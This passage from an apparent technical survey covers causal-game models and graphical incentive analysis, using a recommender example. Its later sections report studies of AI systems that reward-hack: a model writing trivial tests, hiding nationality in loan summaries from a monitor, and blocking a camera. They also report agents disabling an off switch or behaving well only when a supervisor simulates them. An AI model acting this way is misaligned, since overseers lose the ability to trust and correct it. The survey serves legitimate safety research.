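- fixing a mechanism variable, or replacing the way an agent chooses its rule;
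- adding an ordinary variable;
- removing an ordinary variable.

They prove that each operation is a valid intervention and that every intervention is a combination of these operations. The first operation is convenient but not necessary, since one could instead remove a variable and add a new version of it.

For example, suppose the firm in the job market finds a way to see the worker's temperament. This adds an arrow from temperament to the hiring decision, and the firm now hires only hard workers. If the worker does not know this, the worker's rule stays the same, and the three equilibria give the worker 2.5, 2.25 and 1. The last is so low because lazy workers still study for a degree that no longer gets them a job. If the worker does know, the worker has no reason to study and gets 2.5.

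That last answer depends on the rationality relation. If it requires only best responses, there is also an equilibrium in which every hard worker studies because the firm would otherwise reject them, and the worker gets a payoff of 2. The threat doesn't lower the firm's payoff because the firm never has to carry it out, but carrying it out would be against the firm's interests. Subgame perfection excludes such threats by requiring best responses in every self-contained part of the game, including parts that the agents never reach.

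### Specifying how agents reach an equilibrium

Settable systems, which White and Chalak described in 2009, are designed for cases where a researcher knows how the agents learn and wants a single answer. According to Hammond and colleagues, these systems specify the algorithms that agents use to choose actions and the procedure that selects one equilibrium from many. They handle cycles by splitting each variable into a response, which an equation produces, and a setting, which other equations take as input.

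In the job market, such a procedure could have the two sides take turns choosing a best response, each keeping its current rule when no other is better. If the firm starts by hiring everyone, nobody studies, and the worker gets 5 from then on. If it starts by hiring only graduates, everyone studies, and the worker gets 3.5. Each prediction is definite, but its accuracy depends on how well the researcher knows the procedure and the starting point. When the researcher knows neither, it is safer to give a set of answers.

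Hammond and colleagues suggest that settable systems may be more suitable for studying the details of an optimisation or learning process. They caution that causal games are not necessarily appropriate for arbitrary dynamic systems or sets of simultaneous equations, because cycles in a causal game specifically represent equilibria between agents. The basic recommender loop with fixed coefficients is one of these other systems, since its cycle runs between content and interest, and neither side chooses a rule.

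### Equilibrium causal games

Dadgostari and Nazemi define an equilibrium causal game by its players and their possible actions, payoffs and information. The definition also includes the equilibrium concept, the distribution of the disturbances, the rule for selecting one equilibrium from several, what the researcher can observe, and any constraints such as conservation laws. The players' best-response conditions become the equations of a cyclic SCM, so the cycle can run directly between actions rather than between decision rules, as it does in a causal game.

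The four kinds of intervention are fixing a variable, changing a payoff, changing the set of players, and changing the selection rule. After each one, the modeler solves the model again for its new equilibrium. In the job market, for example, a change in custom that moved everyone from the first equilibrium to the third would lower the worker's payoff by 1.5, even though everyone's payoff functions stayed the same.

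As in other cyclic SCMs, the equilibrium is unique if the best responses in every loop form a contraction or, in a linear game with coefficient matrix $B$, if $I - B$ is invertible. Games with several equilibria need a selection rule. The theory covers these games only partially, so most of its results do not apply to a game like the job market.

Researchers can identify some effects from equilibrium data without experiments, for example when they can adjust for all common causes. But they generally cannot identify the effects within a group of agents who all affect one another if nothing outside the group affects them and the disturbances are normally distributed. Dadgostari and Nazemi construct two stable three-variable models with identical covariances. One effect is 0.218 in the first model and −1.352 in the second, so the data do not determine even its sign.

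Knowing that the system is a game can provide a test. In a potential game, a single function captures every player's incentive to change its action. Any two players who affect each other must then do so with the same sign in both directions. In a group of three, the product of the coefficients going around the loop one way must equal the product going the other way:

$$B_{12}B_{23}B_{31} = B_{13}B_{32}B_{21}.$$

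If the coefficients found by experiment violate either condition, the system is not a potential game. The coefficients of an ordinary cyclic SCM need not meet either condition.

### Unknown sensors

The identification problem gets harder when researchers cannot observe the players' actions directly. Suppose they have two measurements of a platform, each an unknown mixture of content and interest. If the first were $(A + 0.5S)/0.6$ and the second $(S + 0.8A)/0.6$, measurements of a platform with no feedback would look the same as perfect measurements of the running example. Dadgostari and Nazemi prove more generally that with two or more variables, unknown wiring and unknown linear sensors, every stable set of coefficients fits the passive data equally well. Shifting the variables does not help, because the shifts pass through the same mixture.

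Experiments that replace a variable's equation can separate the feedback from the sensors. The researcher must also measure how the sensors respond to known shifts in each variable, with and without the replacement. These measurements do not count as targets.

If we replace the recommender's rule with one unrelated to interest, we can compare the sensors' responses before and after to find how far each shift moved content under the original rule. A unit shift in the recommender's equation moved it by 1.67, and a unit shift in the user's equation moved it by 0.83. Dividing 0.83 by 1.67 gives $a = 0.5$. Since 1.67 equals $1/(1 - ab)$, $ab = 0.4$ and $b = 0.8$. Intervening on the recommender alone is therefore enough to find both coefficients. But if the recommender had ignored interest under its original rule, $a$ and $ab$ would both be zero, and $b$ could have any value.

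More generally, when there are $d$ variables and the wiring is unknown, $d - 1$ targets are enough if the one remaining variable directly affects all the others. Otherwise the researcher must target all $d$. For example, if content affects interest, interest affects watch time and watch time affects content, each variable directly affects only one other, so all three must be targets. A researcher who already knows that these are the only direct effects needs just one target. There is no general formula for the number of targets when the wiring is known.

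These counts assume linear equations and linear sensors. With nonlinear sensors, some experiments cannot even show which variables belong together, and the general problem is still unsolved.

### A carbon tax in an electricity market

Dadgostari and Nazemi test a payoff intervention in a simulated wholesale electricity market. Five firms, with costs between $20 and $45 per megawatt-hour (MWh), decide how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. For every extra MWh its rivals produce, a firm's best output falls by half a MWh. If all five firms responded to one another simultaneously, any error in total output would double and change sign each round. The best responses are therefore not a contraction, but $I - B$ is invertible, so there is exactly one equilibrium, with a price of about $55.

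A carbon tax of $30 per ton raises costs most for the firms with the highest emissions per MWh. Total emissions fall from 194.6 to 151.4 tons (22.2%) because the firms produce less overall and production shifts between them. The equilibrium causal game predicts every firm's output exactly. A model that leaves out costs and is trained only on changes in demand is off by an average of 13.5 MWh per firm. A model trained on data in which costs vary predicts the outputs almost perfectly.

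The error is zero because the same equations generated the data and made the prediction. The experiment still illustrates that knowledge of a market's structure can replace data on past cost changes. The equations also predict that if the most expensive firm closed, its 21.9 MWh would disappear, but its rivals would produce more, so total output would fall by only 4.4 MWh. In a real market, the accuracy of both predictions would depend on whether the firms compete as the model assumes.

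## What does a diagram unrolled over time say about incentives?

Predicting an equilibrium requires numerical payoffs and costs, and often a rule for choosing among several solutions. A modeller who knows only which variables affect which can still unroll the loop in time and follow the arrows to work out what an agent might gain from influencing. Everitt and colleagues provide tests for this, which cover diagrams with a single decision. In a longer chain, the modeller therefore fixes the rules for later decisions in advance and treats those decisions as chance variables.

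### Influence as a means

An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable $X$ if influencing $X$ is a means of raising its utility. To make this exact, let $X_d$ be the value that $X$ would have had if the agent had chosen $d$. Let $U_{X_d}$ be the utility when $X$ takes that value but everything else still follows from the agent's actual choice. Given its observations $o$, the agent has the incentive if, under every optimal policy, some $d$ makes

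$$E[U_{X_d} \mid o] \neq E[U \mid o].$$

In one turn of the recommender's chain, $S_1 \to A_1 \to S_2$, the platform that earns more from users whose interests persist has utility $U = 0.625\,S_1S_2 - A_1^2/2$. For a user with $S_1 = 1$, the best content is $A_1 = 0.5$, which gives an expected utility of $0.25 - 0.125 = 0.125$. If tomorrow's interest responded as if the content had been 1, but the cost term $A_1^2/2$ were still calculated with content of 0.5, expected utility would be $0.5 - 0.125 = 0.375$. Because this differs from 0.125, the platform has an instrumental control incentive on $S_2$. For a user with $S_1 = 0$, the platform earns nothing from tomorrow's interest, so it has no such incentive.

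A diagram admits such an incentive on $X$ exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision through $X$ to a utility node, as $A_1 \to S_2 \to U$ does here. The path is necessary because the agent's choice cannot change $X$ if no path leads from the decision to $X$, and changing $X$ cannot change $U$ if no path leads from $X$ to a utility node. In both cases, the two expectations are equal. To show that the path is also sufficient, Everitt and colleagues produce the incentive by making each variable on the path copy the one before it, as in the proof that experiments can find every decision.

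The criterion therefore never misses an incentive, and no test that uses only the graph could rule out more. But a path means only that some set of equations with this graph produces the incentive. If users barely reacted to content, with $b = 0.001$, the graph would be the same, but the platform's best coefficient would be about 0.0006 instead of 0.5. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot compare how strong incentives are.

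The arrows must also match the real causal relations. If tomorrow's interest were exactly 0.8 times today's content, with no disturbance, a diagram in which earnings depended directly on content would predict the same earnings as the correct diagram under every policy. But it would leave out the path from content to earnings through interest. Everitt and colleagues use a similar pair of diagrams to show that a model can correctly predict the results of every policy and still imply the wrong incentives.

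### Today's interest or tomorrow's

Whether the path exists depends on which days' interest the platform counts. Suppose it chooses $A_1$ to maximise the user's total interest on those days, minus a penalty of $A_1^2/2$, and later content follows the usual rule with $a = 0.5$.

| Interest that the platform counts | Later variables it has an incentive to control | Best $A_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $S_1$ | None | 0 |
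| $S_2$ | $S_2$ | 0.8 |
| $S_3$ only | $S_2$, $A_2$, $S_3$ | 0.32 |
| $S_2$ and $S_3$ | $S_2$, $A_2$, $S_3$ | 1.12 |
| All later days | All later interest and content | 1.33 |

The user's interest today is already set when the platform picks the content, so no path leads from that choice to today's interest. If the platform's objective counts tomorrow's interest, a path runs from the choice through tomorrow's interest to the objective, and the platform has an incentive to influence it. The platform still has this incentive if its objective counts only interest on the day after tomorrow, because the choice can affect that interest only through tomorrow's.

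Whether a recommender has an incentive to change a user's interest can depend on when the platform measures that interest. Monday's content cannot affect a reading of "Monday's interest" taken that morning. If the platform takes the reading at midnight instead, it is $S_2$ in the notation used here, and even a recommender trained only on same-day scores has an incentive to change it.

The platform's utility could instead depend on today's clicks, with $U = 0.5\,S_1A_1 - A_1^2/2$. The best rule is still $A_1 = 0.5\,S_1$, as it was for the platform that profits from persistent interest. Each unit of content still raises tomorrow's interest by 0.8, but this is now a side effect, since no path to utility passes through $S_2$. Users would notice no difference between the two platforms as long as $b$ stayed at 0.8. So a design without a control incentive can influence people just as much as a design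 with one.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes instrumental control incentives from intention, although the two share graphical criteria. Intention concerns an agent's reasons for choosing its policy, whereas an instrumental control incentive concerns whether optimal policies would gain or lose from control over the variable.

### What the agent responds to

A variable has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it, meaning that some intervention on the variable would change the decision. The diagram admits a response incentive on $X$ exactly when a path of arrows leads from $X$ to the decision after the useless information links are deleted. A link is useless to the agent if the observed variable is d-separated from every utility that the decision affects, given the decision and the other observations.

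For the platforms in the table, today's interest $S_1$ doesn't help predict later interest once the content is known. The link from $S_1$ to $A_1$ can therefore be removed, and the best content is the same for every user. The link remains for the platform that counts clicks, because $S_1$ affects its utility directly.

Everitt and colleagues apply the test to a university that predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. In their diagram, race affects which school a student attends, the school affects the grade, and gender has no effect on the grade. An accurate predictor then has no incentive to respond to gender, but it does have one to respond to race, even though it never observes race. Withholding the name of the school from the predictor removes that incentive.

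### What carries over to the next day

A diagram of many days can hide an incentive if it omits an arrow between days. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) builds such models by repeating a single period and connecting the copies through "bridge" variables. In its example, a consumer who spends more today has less to spend tomorrow, so savings are the bridge variable. If today's spending also raises the standard by which the consumer judges tomorrow's spending, it affects later utility in a second way, and the bridge variables must capture that effect too.

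If heavy content today made users harder to please tomorrow, the recommender would have a second path of influence besides the one through interest. A designer who blocked the path through interest but left this effect out of the diagram would miss an incentive to keep users easy to please.

Benthall and Lujan also let the discount factor, the weight on the next period's utility, vary with the state, which can create an additional incentive. Suppose the platform weights tomorrow's earnings by the probability that the user returns, and content affects that probability. The discount factor then lies on a path from content to utility, so the platform may gain from influencing it.

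### Cutting the path

In Everitt and colleagues' recommender diagram, posts influence the user's opinions, and posts and opinions together determine clicks. The recommender therefore has a control incentive on opinions, and might stir up strong emotions because emotional users click more predictably. Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding it instead for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions, which removes the path from posts through opinions to the reward. The prediction must leave out the effects of earlier posts. One way to do this is to train the model to predict how many clicks each post would get if the platform offered it on its own.

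Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, describe this design as a special case of their own. They want to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through behaviour that its designers would not want. Their target is hacks that take several steps, such as blocking a sensor now to collect reward later. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains each action on its own reward plus all later ones. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", trains action $a_i$ only on

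$$r_i^I + r_i^A,$$

where $r_i^I$ is the immediate reward and $r_i^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing the outcome. The agent can still learn long plans, as long as each step looks sensible to the overseer.

The theorem follows from the path criterion. Let $s_i$ be the state that results from action $a_i$. Under ordinary training, the path $a_i \to s_i \to s_{i+1} \to \dots \to s_j \to r_j$ reaches every later reward, so the agent has a control incentive on all states and rewards from $s_i$ and $r_i$ onward. Under MONA, later rewards are not utilities for this decision, so the agent has control incentives only on $s_i$, $r_i^I$ and $r_i^A$, which still give it a reason to mislead the overseer.

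Since $s_i$ comes after the action, it corresponds to tomorrow's interest, $S_2$, in the running example. If the platform rewards each recommendation based on the interest that immediately follows it, MONA removes the incentive on $S_3$ and everything later but leaves the one on $S_2$.

### Three tests of MONA

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training on three tasks, using the same rewards for both methods. In two of the tasks, they trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model.

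In the coding task, the model wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then a program to solve it. A second model graded the tests for correctness but not coverage, and the program's score was mainly the share of those tests it passed. After about 500 steps of ordinary training, the model was repeating one trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, it tested only a list that was already sorted and submitted a program that returned its input unchanged. With MONA, the model earned less measured reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests. Each method had ten runs.

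In the loan task, the model summarised an application without mentioning nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With 1 point for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, the best possible score without nationality is $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$. MONA scored roughly this in five runs. Ordinary training scored higher, although a monitor found almost no mention of nationality in the summaries. The ordinarily trained model had learned to describe the same finances more negatively for English applicants, whom the researchers had marked for rejection, than for Welsh ones. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, its score fell sharply, but MONA's did not.

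The third task was a small grid world with a 50-step limit. The agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into a hole and lost 0.01 per step. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, so an agent that first blocked the camera could score twice. With accurate approval and a horizon of one step, the agent pushed in one box, as intended. It blocked the camera more often as the horizon grew. With noisy approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but at some horizons it still performed well without reward hacking.

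The tasks with language models had only two steps, so only the grid world provides evidence about longer plans. The benefit was also easily lost in the loan task. The hidden signals about nationality returned when the researchers based approval on the decision that a frozen model made from each summary. This kind of approval restores the path from the summary through the later decision to the reward.

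MONA gives up performance when the best plan is one that the overseer would not recognise. In the loan task, the loss is the 30% of cases in which cash flow gives the wrong answer. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that MONA could have found AlphaGo's move 37, a winning Go move that baffled experts. In theory, MONA loses nothing if the overseer's approval equals the true long-run value of each action under an optimal policy. If the approval equals the value under an expert's policy, MONA does at least as well as the expert. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, whose hacks they thought developers could still detect and fix.

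Removing an incentive does not guarantee good behaviour. A short-sighted agent can still take the first step of a hack, without planning the rest, if that step is rewarded immediately. A longer horizon also does not always bring more reward. In one three-step example, an agent that looks one step ahead receives 91, the maximum, while one that looks two steps ahead receives −91.

### When a human can override the action

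The diagrams so far assume that the agent's chosen action is always executed. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) drops this assumption. In its modified-action Markov decision process, the probability of executing action $a$ in state $s$ is $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$, which can depend on the agent's whole policy $\pi$. This covers both a supervisor who blocks dangerous actions and a robot with a damaged arm. Since the agent no longer fully controls its actions, the paper's diagram shows the policy itself as the decision, with an information link from the override rule $P_A$.

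An agent that takes overrides into account might steer toward states where they are rarer, for instance by disabling an off switch. It might also shape its policy so that the supervisor sees no reason to step in. Whether training produces either behaviour depends on the learning algorithm, because different algorithms make different assumptions about what follows an action:

- *Q-learning* assumes that the best available action will come next. It learns the policy that would be optimal without overrides.
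- *Virtual Sarsa* assumes that the next action will come from the agent's own policy, and it also learns to ignore overrides.
- *Empirical Sarsa* uses the next action that actually took place. It allows for future overrides but not for an override of the current action.
- *Evolution strategies* try out whole policies and favour those that earn the most, so they allow for every override.

Langlois and Everitt tested the algorithms in a task where the agent asks to work either in a simulation or in reality and gets its wish 90% of the time. Completing the task earns 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 and 3. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor simulates its policy. If the simulated agent exploits the flaw, the supervisor aborts the task, which costs the agent 3. All 100 training runs of each algorithm ended in the same policy, and the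 expected rewards follow from these rules:

| Algorithm | Asks for | In the simulation | In reality | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit, but the supervisor aborts | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit, but the supervisor aborts | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes the task | Exploits | 2.7 |

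An agent that asked for reality and always completed the task honestly would earn 1.8. Evolution strategies earn more by behaving well only in the simulation. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably preferable despite their low rewards, because their failures make the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

Ignoring overrides can also do harm. In a grid world with an off switch, Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa left the switch alone, while the other two algorithms learned to disable it. In another grid world, the agent could drink whisky for a small reward, but most of its actions then became random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa drank the whisky, while the other two avoided it. Designers could get the right behaviour in both cases by treating the whisky's effect as part of the environment, not as an override.

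Empirical Sarsa reintroduces a loop because its policy must be the best response to values that depend on the policy. Langlois and Everitt give an example in which no policy meets this condition, just as no level of interest satisfied the contrary user's equations. In the example, an override applies only if the agent is certain to choose a particular action. If it is less than certain to do so, that action is worth at least 2.8 and the best alternative is worth 2, so the agent should always choose it. Once it does, the override reduces the action's value to −0.8.

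Kenton and colleagues redraw the model because the information link could suggest that the agent sees each override before it acts. In their version, the decision depends only on the state, and a separate chance variable represents the action after any override. Decision rules appear only in the mechanised graph.

### What the diagram holds fixed

Every result from the path criterion takes the equations outside the decision as given. Everitt and colleagues note that the modeller has to know the causal structure, which is often realistic when the designers chose it themselves. They also note that relationships that change over time are hard to represent in causal diagrams.

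In the running example, the diagram treats the user's coefficient $b$ as a constant, although wary users would lower it if the platform raised $a$. The proposal to reward predicted clicks also assumes a fixed prediction model. If the platform keeps retraining that model on users the recommender has already influenced, the recommender's policy affects its own future rewards. The unrolled diagram would not show this path because it has no nodes for the rules that produce users' reactions and the recommender's rewards.

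## How do incentives change when the loop runs through training?

Training can reward a recommender for influencing its users even when no single recommendation gives it a reason to. Suppose the user's disturbance $U_S$ in the running example has mean 1 instead of 0, so that users have some interest in the topic even without recommendations. The recommender's score each day is that day's interest, $S_t$. It sees $S_t$ before it picks $A_t$, so its choice cannot change that day's score. A learner that judges each choice only by the same day's score therefore has no reason to prefer any level of content.

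Now suppose the platform runs many copies of the recommender, each with its own coefficient $a$ and its own users, and keeps the copies with the highest average score over a long period. Averaging $S_{t+1} = bA_t + U_{S,t+1}$ over many days gives $\bar S = ab\bar S + 1$, so

$$\bar S = \frac{1}{1-ab}.$$

With $b = 0.8$, average interest is 1 at $a = 0$, 1.67 at $a = 0.5$ and 5 at $a = 1$. Selection therefore favours strong feedback, although no copy plans ahead and each day's score depends only on that day's interest. If interest starts at 1 everywhere, a copy with $a = 0.5$ averages 1 on the first day, 1.4 on the second and 1.56 on the third. A copy with $a = 0$ stays at 1, so two days are enough to tell the copies apart.

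Farquhar and colleagues proved that an agent trained with MONA, which uses a short training horizon, has no control incentive on later states. But the theorem concerns the training of individual actions, so a developer who trained many such agents and kept the ones with the best long-run results could bring the incentive back.

### Three drawings of one system

Under the path criterion, there is no incentive to influence interest in the unrolled diagram $S_1 \to A_1 \to S_2$ with the score attached to $S_1$. The same holds over more days if each day's content is a decision with only that day's score as its utility. A path appears if the modeller makes the whole rule the decision and the long-run average its utility, because the rule affects $A_1$ and, through it, $S_2$, which counts toward the average. Everitt and colleagues allow this, since their single decision can be the choice of a policy,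 but the modeller has to know beforehand that training compares whole policies.

The cyclic graph has arrows both ways between content $A$ and interest $S$, and the score depends on $S$. This creates a path from content through interest to the score, so the same criterion would indicate an incentive however the platform trains the recommender. Every variable in a loop is both a cause and an effect of every other, and the graph doesn't show which day's interest came before the content.

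Losing the time order also makes side effects look like means. A platform that earns from today's clicks has no incentive to change tomorrow's interest, even though its content does change it. The cyclic graph uses a single variable $S$ for interest at all times. Content $A$ affects $S$, and clicks depend on it, so the path criterion would imply an incentive to change interest. If earnings depended on content alone, the route through interest would be $A \to S \to A \to$ earnings, which passes through content twice. Acyclic graphs have no such routes, so the theorem behind the criterion doesn't establish whether they indicate an incentive.

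A modeller could skip the criterion and apply the definition of the incentive directly, since the cyclic model has a unique solution. Without a cap on $a$, average interest grows without limit as $a$ approaches 1.25, so no policy is optimal. If the platform caps $a$ at 0.5, the best policy gives an average interest of 1.67. The average would be 1 if interest took the value it would have had under $A = 0$. Because these averages differ, the recommender has the incentive. This conclusion is correct if training selects on long-run averages, but not if the recommender learns day by day.

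Experiments on the mechanisms distinguish selection from day-by-day learning, because a change in the users' mechanism changes the recommender's rule only under selection. Let $a$ lie anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5. With $b = 0.8$, selection picks $a = 0.5$. If users turned against whatever the platform showed them, with $b = -0.8$, selection would pick $a = -0.5$, and average interest would again be 1.67. Every value of $a$ is equally good for the day-by-day learner whichever value $b$ takes, so it has no incentive to change $a$.

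| Drawing | Day-by-day learner | Selection on long-run average |
|---|---|---|
| Unrolled, with each day's content as a decision | No incentive | No incentive (wrong) |
| Cyclic | Incentive (wrong) | Incentive |
| Mechanised | Rule ignores how users react | Rule adapts to how users react |

Even a mechanised graph can miss this influence, which runs through the distribution of today's interest. The mean of that distribution, $1/(1-ab)$, depends on both rules. Leave-one-out discovery holds the distribution fixed while changing $b$, so it would find no response. Kenton and colleagues assume that agents do not exploit the effects of their own rules on other mechanisms, and they leave open which agents learn to do so. Selection on long-run averages can produce agents that do.

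### A missing definition

No published definition of a control incentive appears to cover graphs with cycles between ordinary variables. Everitt and colleagues define their diagrams as acyclic, and *Human Control* (2023), which uses the same framework, considers only acyclic diagrams. Hammond and colleagues observed in 2023 that existing incentive concepts covered one agent making one decision, and hoped that causal games would extend them. They suggest asking, for example, whether an agent has a given incentive in at least one rational outcome of a game. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) also leaves incentive analysis on mechanised graphs to later work, and notes that agents with different decision theories will face different incentives.

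More recent work comes close without filling the gap. Mishra and colleagues use interventions on causal games to evaluate and modify incentive structures. Dadgostari and Nazemi allow cycles directly between players' actions and give every player a payoff, but their main results concern independences and the identification of effects. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) solves a linear cycle of one human and two machine agents at equilibrium, with coefficients $\beta_1$, $\beta_2$ and $\beta_3$, and derives an interaction term of

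$$\frac{\beta_1\beta_2\beta_3}{1-\beta_1\beta_2\beta_3}.$$

The corresponding term for the recommender, $ab/(1-ab)$, is 0.67, which equals the extra interest that selection rewards. But the paper is about who is accountable for an outcome, not which variables an agent has reason to influence.

A definition of incentives for cyclic graphs would have to specify what the agent chooses. If the agent chooses a fixed level of content, one more unit raises interest by 0.8, but if it adds one unit to its rule and leaves the feedback running, interest rises by 1.33. The definition would also need to specify a timescale, because the day-by-day learner and the selected recommender have the same cyclic graph.

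### A recommender paid for predicted clicks

Training can also create a loop through the reward. Everitt and colleagues proposed rewarding a recommender based on the clicks that a separate model predicts. By the path criterion, such a recommender has no instrumental control incentive on the user's later opinions.

Kenton and colleagues point out that the conclusion depends on where the click model comes from. Developers commonly fit such a model to past users' clicks, which already reflect how posts changed those users' opinions. If people began to react differently to posts, the fitted model would change, then the reward, and then the recommender's policy. The mechanised graph therefore has an arrow from the mechanism of later opinions to the mechanism of the reward, and another from the mechanism of the reward to the recommender's policy. They interpret this path as goal-directed influence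 on users, because the recommender adapts to how its posts change people.

The running example shows that the redesign may achieve little. The platform has utility $0.625\,S_1S_2 - A_1^2/2$, and the redesign replaces tomorrow's interest $S_2$ with a prediction $\hat b A_1$, where developers estimate $\hat b$ from past users. The reward now depends only on $S_1$ and $A_1$, so no path to it passes through $S_2$. But the best coefficient is $a = 0.625\,\hat b$, so an accurate estimate of $\hat b = 0.8$ gives $a = 0.5$, the same as before the redesign.

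Everitt and colleagues had anticipated part of the problem, since they required the model to predict what the original user would click. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, work out that reading. They treat the proposal as freezing the user's preferences at their current value when calculating the reward. In the example, this means replacing $S_2$ with $S_1$:

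| What the reward uses for tomorrow's interest | Best a if b = 0.8 | Best a if b = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Tomorrow's measured interest | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| A prediction fitted to past users | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Today's interest | 0 | 0 |

When interest is frozen, the recommender's rule no longer depends on how users react, so the original conclusion still holds. The coefficient is zero because this platform's only reason to show content was its effect on tomorrow's interest. If the platform also earned $0.5\,S_1A_1$ from today's clicks, every entry in the table would rise by 0.5, and the third recommender would still match content to interest.

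Both readings fit the same influence diagram. Kenton and colleagues conclude that graphical incentive analysis is trustworthy only when no arrows enter the mechanisms of non-decision variables. An influence diagram is enough to work out which mechanisms affect a decision rule, but it cannot show an arrow running from users' reactions into the reward function. They consider the condition reasonable in many settings, since modellers often assume independent mechanisms, and suggest that incentive analysis could be extended to dependent ones. The condition fails for a click model fitted to users, for users who grow wary of an eager recommender, and for the selected recommender, whose rule affects the distribution of today's interest.

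### Freezing what the agent should not use

Farquhar and colleagues' 2022 paper generalises the frozen-preference idea. It calls part of the world, such as a person's political beliefs, "delicate" if designers cannot easily specify a good reward for it and deliberate action could easily harm it. The agent's objective counts only the effects of its actions that do not pass through the delicate variables. To calculate this objective, designers give those variables the values they would have had under some default behaviour. Designers can simulate a trusted default policy, assume a rule for how the variables drift, or freeze them. In each case, the values must not depend on the agent's action.

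In one example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream. The long path is worth 1 because the ice cream melts on the way. The short path is worth 10, but a person is standing on it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and collects 10. If the reward is calculated as if the person were still on the path, pushing gains nothing, and the agent takes the long path. It still takes the short path if the person has fallen into the river by accident, so it can respond to a delicate variable without using it as a means.

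Designers need to know more than the diagram shows to use the method. Beyond a single time step, experiments alone generally cannot identify the required effects, so designers need a simulation or further assumptions.

*Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021) describes another difficulty. A mobile game picks opponents so that players will buy expensive weapons. A player who loses to someone with a sword learns to use swords and buys a cheap one. A player who loses to someone with a flashy mace learns to use maces, but also overrates the mace and buys it. Designers try to remove the manipulation by asking what the second player would buy with the new skills but the original opinion of the weapons. No such player appears in the data, because skills and opinions always change together. A model that attributes the purchase to the skills therefore fits the data perfectly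 and still predicts that this player will buy the mace, so the game keeps choosing the opponent with the mace.

The reply was that the absence of a control incentive does not rule out influence as a side effect, and the word "instrumental" was added to the original proposal's term to make this clear. Armstrong answered that the danger is greater, since the system can learn to behave as if it were manipulating the player on purpose. His objection seems right for any predictor trained only on what users actually did.

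A comment under the post gives a case where the fix does help. A site suggests five posts in a row, and a user who does not click leaves. Users click on each cat post with probability 0.5. They click on a first panda post with probability 0.4, but reading it makes them click on every later panda post. Five cat posts bring 0.97 clicks on average, and five panda posts bring 2. A recommender that calculates clicks from the user's original opinions leaves out the effect of reading the first panda post, so it shows cats.

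### An actor and its critic

A learning system can also pursue an outcome that none of its parts has an incentive to influence. In actor-critic methods, which are common in reinforcement learning, one component chooses actions and another evaluates them. Kenton and colleagues model a single step. The critic outputs a list $Q$ with a predicted reward for each action. The actor chooses an action $A$, which determines a state $S$ and then a reward $R$. The actor's utility is the predicted reward for its action, $Y = Q(A)$. The critic's utility is $W = -(R - Y)^2$, which is highest when that prediction is accurate.

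A modeller might reasonably treat the critic as the only agent and the actor as a fixed part of its environment. The only path from the critic's decision to its utility is then $Q \to Y \to W$. Neither the state nor the reward is on this path, so by the path criterion, the critic has no incentive to influence either. Kenton and colleagues credit Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, with raising this case in 2019 as a reason to doubt incentive analysis.

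The conclusion is wrong for the system as a whole. Suppose the left action earns a reward of 1 and the right action earns 3. A trained critic outputs 1 for left and 3 for right, so the actor goes right. If we swap the rewards and retrain both components, the critic outputs 3 for left and 1 for right, so the actor goes left. The system changes its behaviour to obtain the higher reward, although the critic's utility is 0 in both cases and the actor responds only to the critic.

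The procedure for discovering agents finds two in this system, the actor and the critic. A change in how actions affect the state alters the critic's rule directly, and alters the actor's rule only through the critic's. The resulting diagram is correct, but the incentive criterion covers only a single agent, so it can't be applied here. Kenton and colleagues say that a useful multi-agent incentive concept would have to capture the combined influence of the actor and critic.

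A coarser diagram leaves out $Q$, $Y$ and $W$ and treats the whole system as one agent that chooses $A$ to obtain $R$. As expected, this agent has an incentive to influence both the state and the reward, through the path $A \to S \to R$. The coarse diagram is the most useful of the three for a safety analysis, despite having the least detail. The single-agent diagram with the critic fails because it leaves out the actor's adaptation, which turns accurate predictions into pursuit of reward.

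### Selection that uncovers an incentive

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tests whether real learning algorithms pick up incentives of this kind. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a learner's data that its own behaviour causes, such as a recommender changing its users' interests. An incentive to cause such a shift is "hidden" if the shift would improve performance but the learner would not discover this even with unlimited experience. Changing the training method can reveal a hidden incentive.

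The method they mainly studied is population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In one test, a learner repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with its future self. Cooperating lowered the current reward by 0.5 and raised the next one by 1. Constant cooperation gave a reward of 0 per step and constant defection gave −0.5, but a learner trained only on the current reward should always defect. Without the periodic replacement, learners almost always did. With it, they often learned to cooperate, especially when the population was large and replacement was frequent. Cooperation is harmless here, but it shows that a supposedly short-sighted learner had learned to give up immediate reward for a larger reward later.

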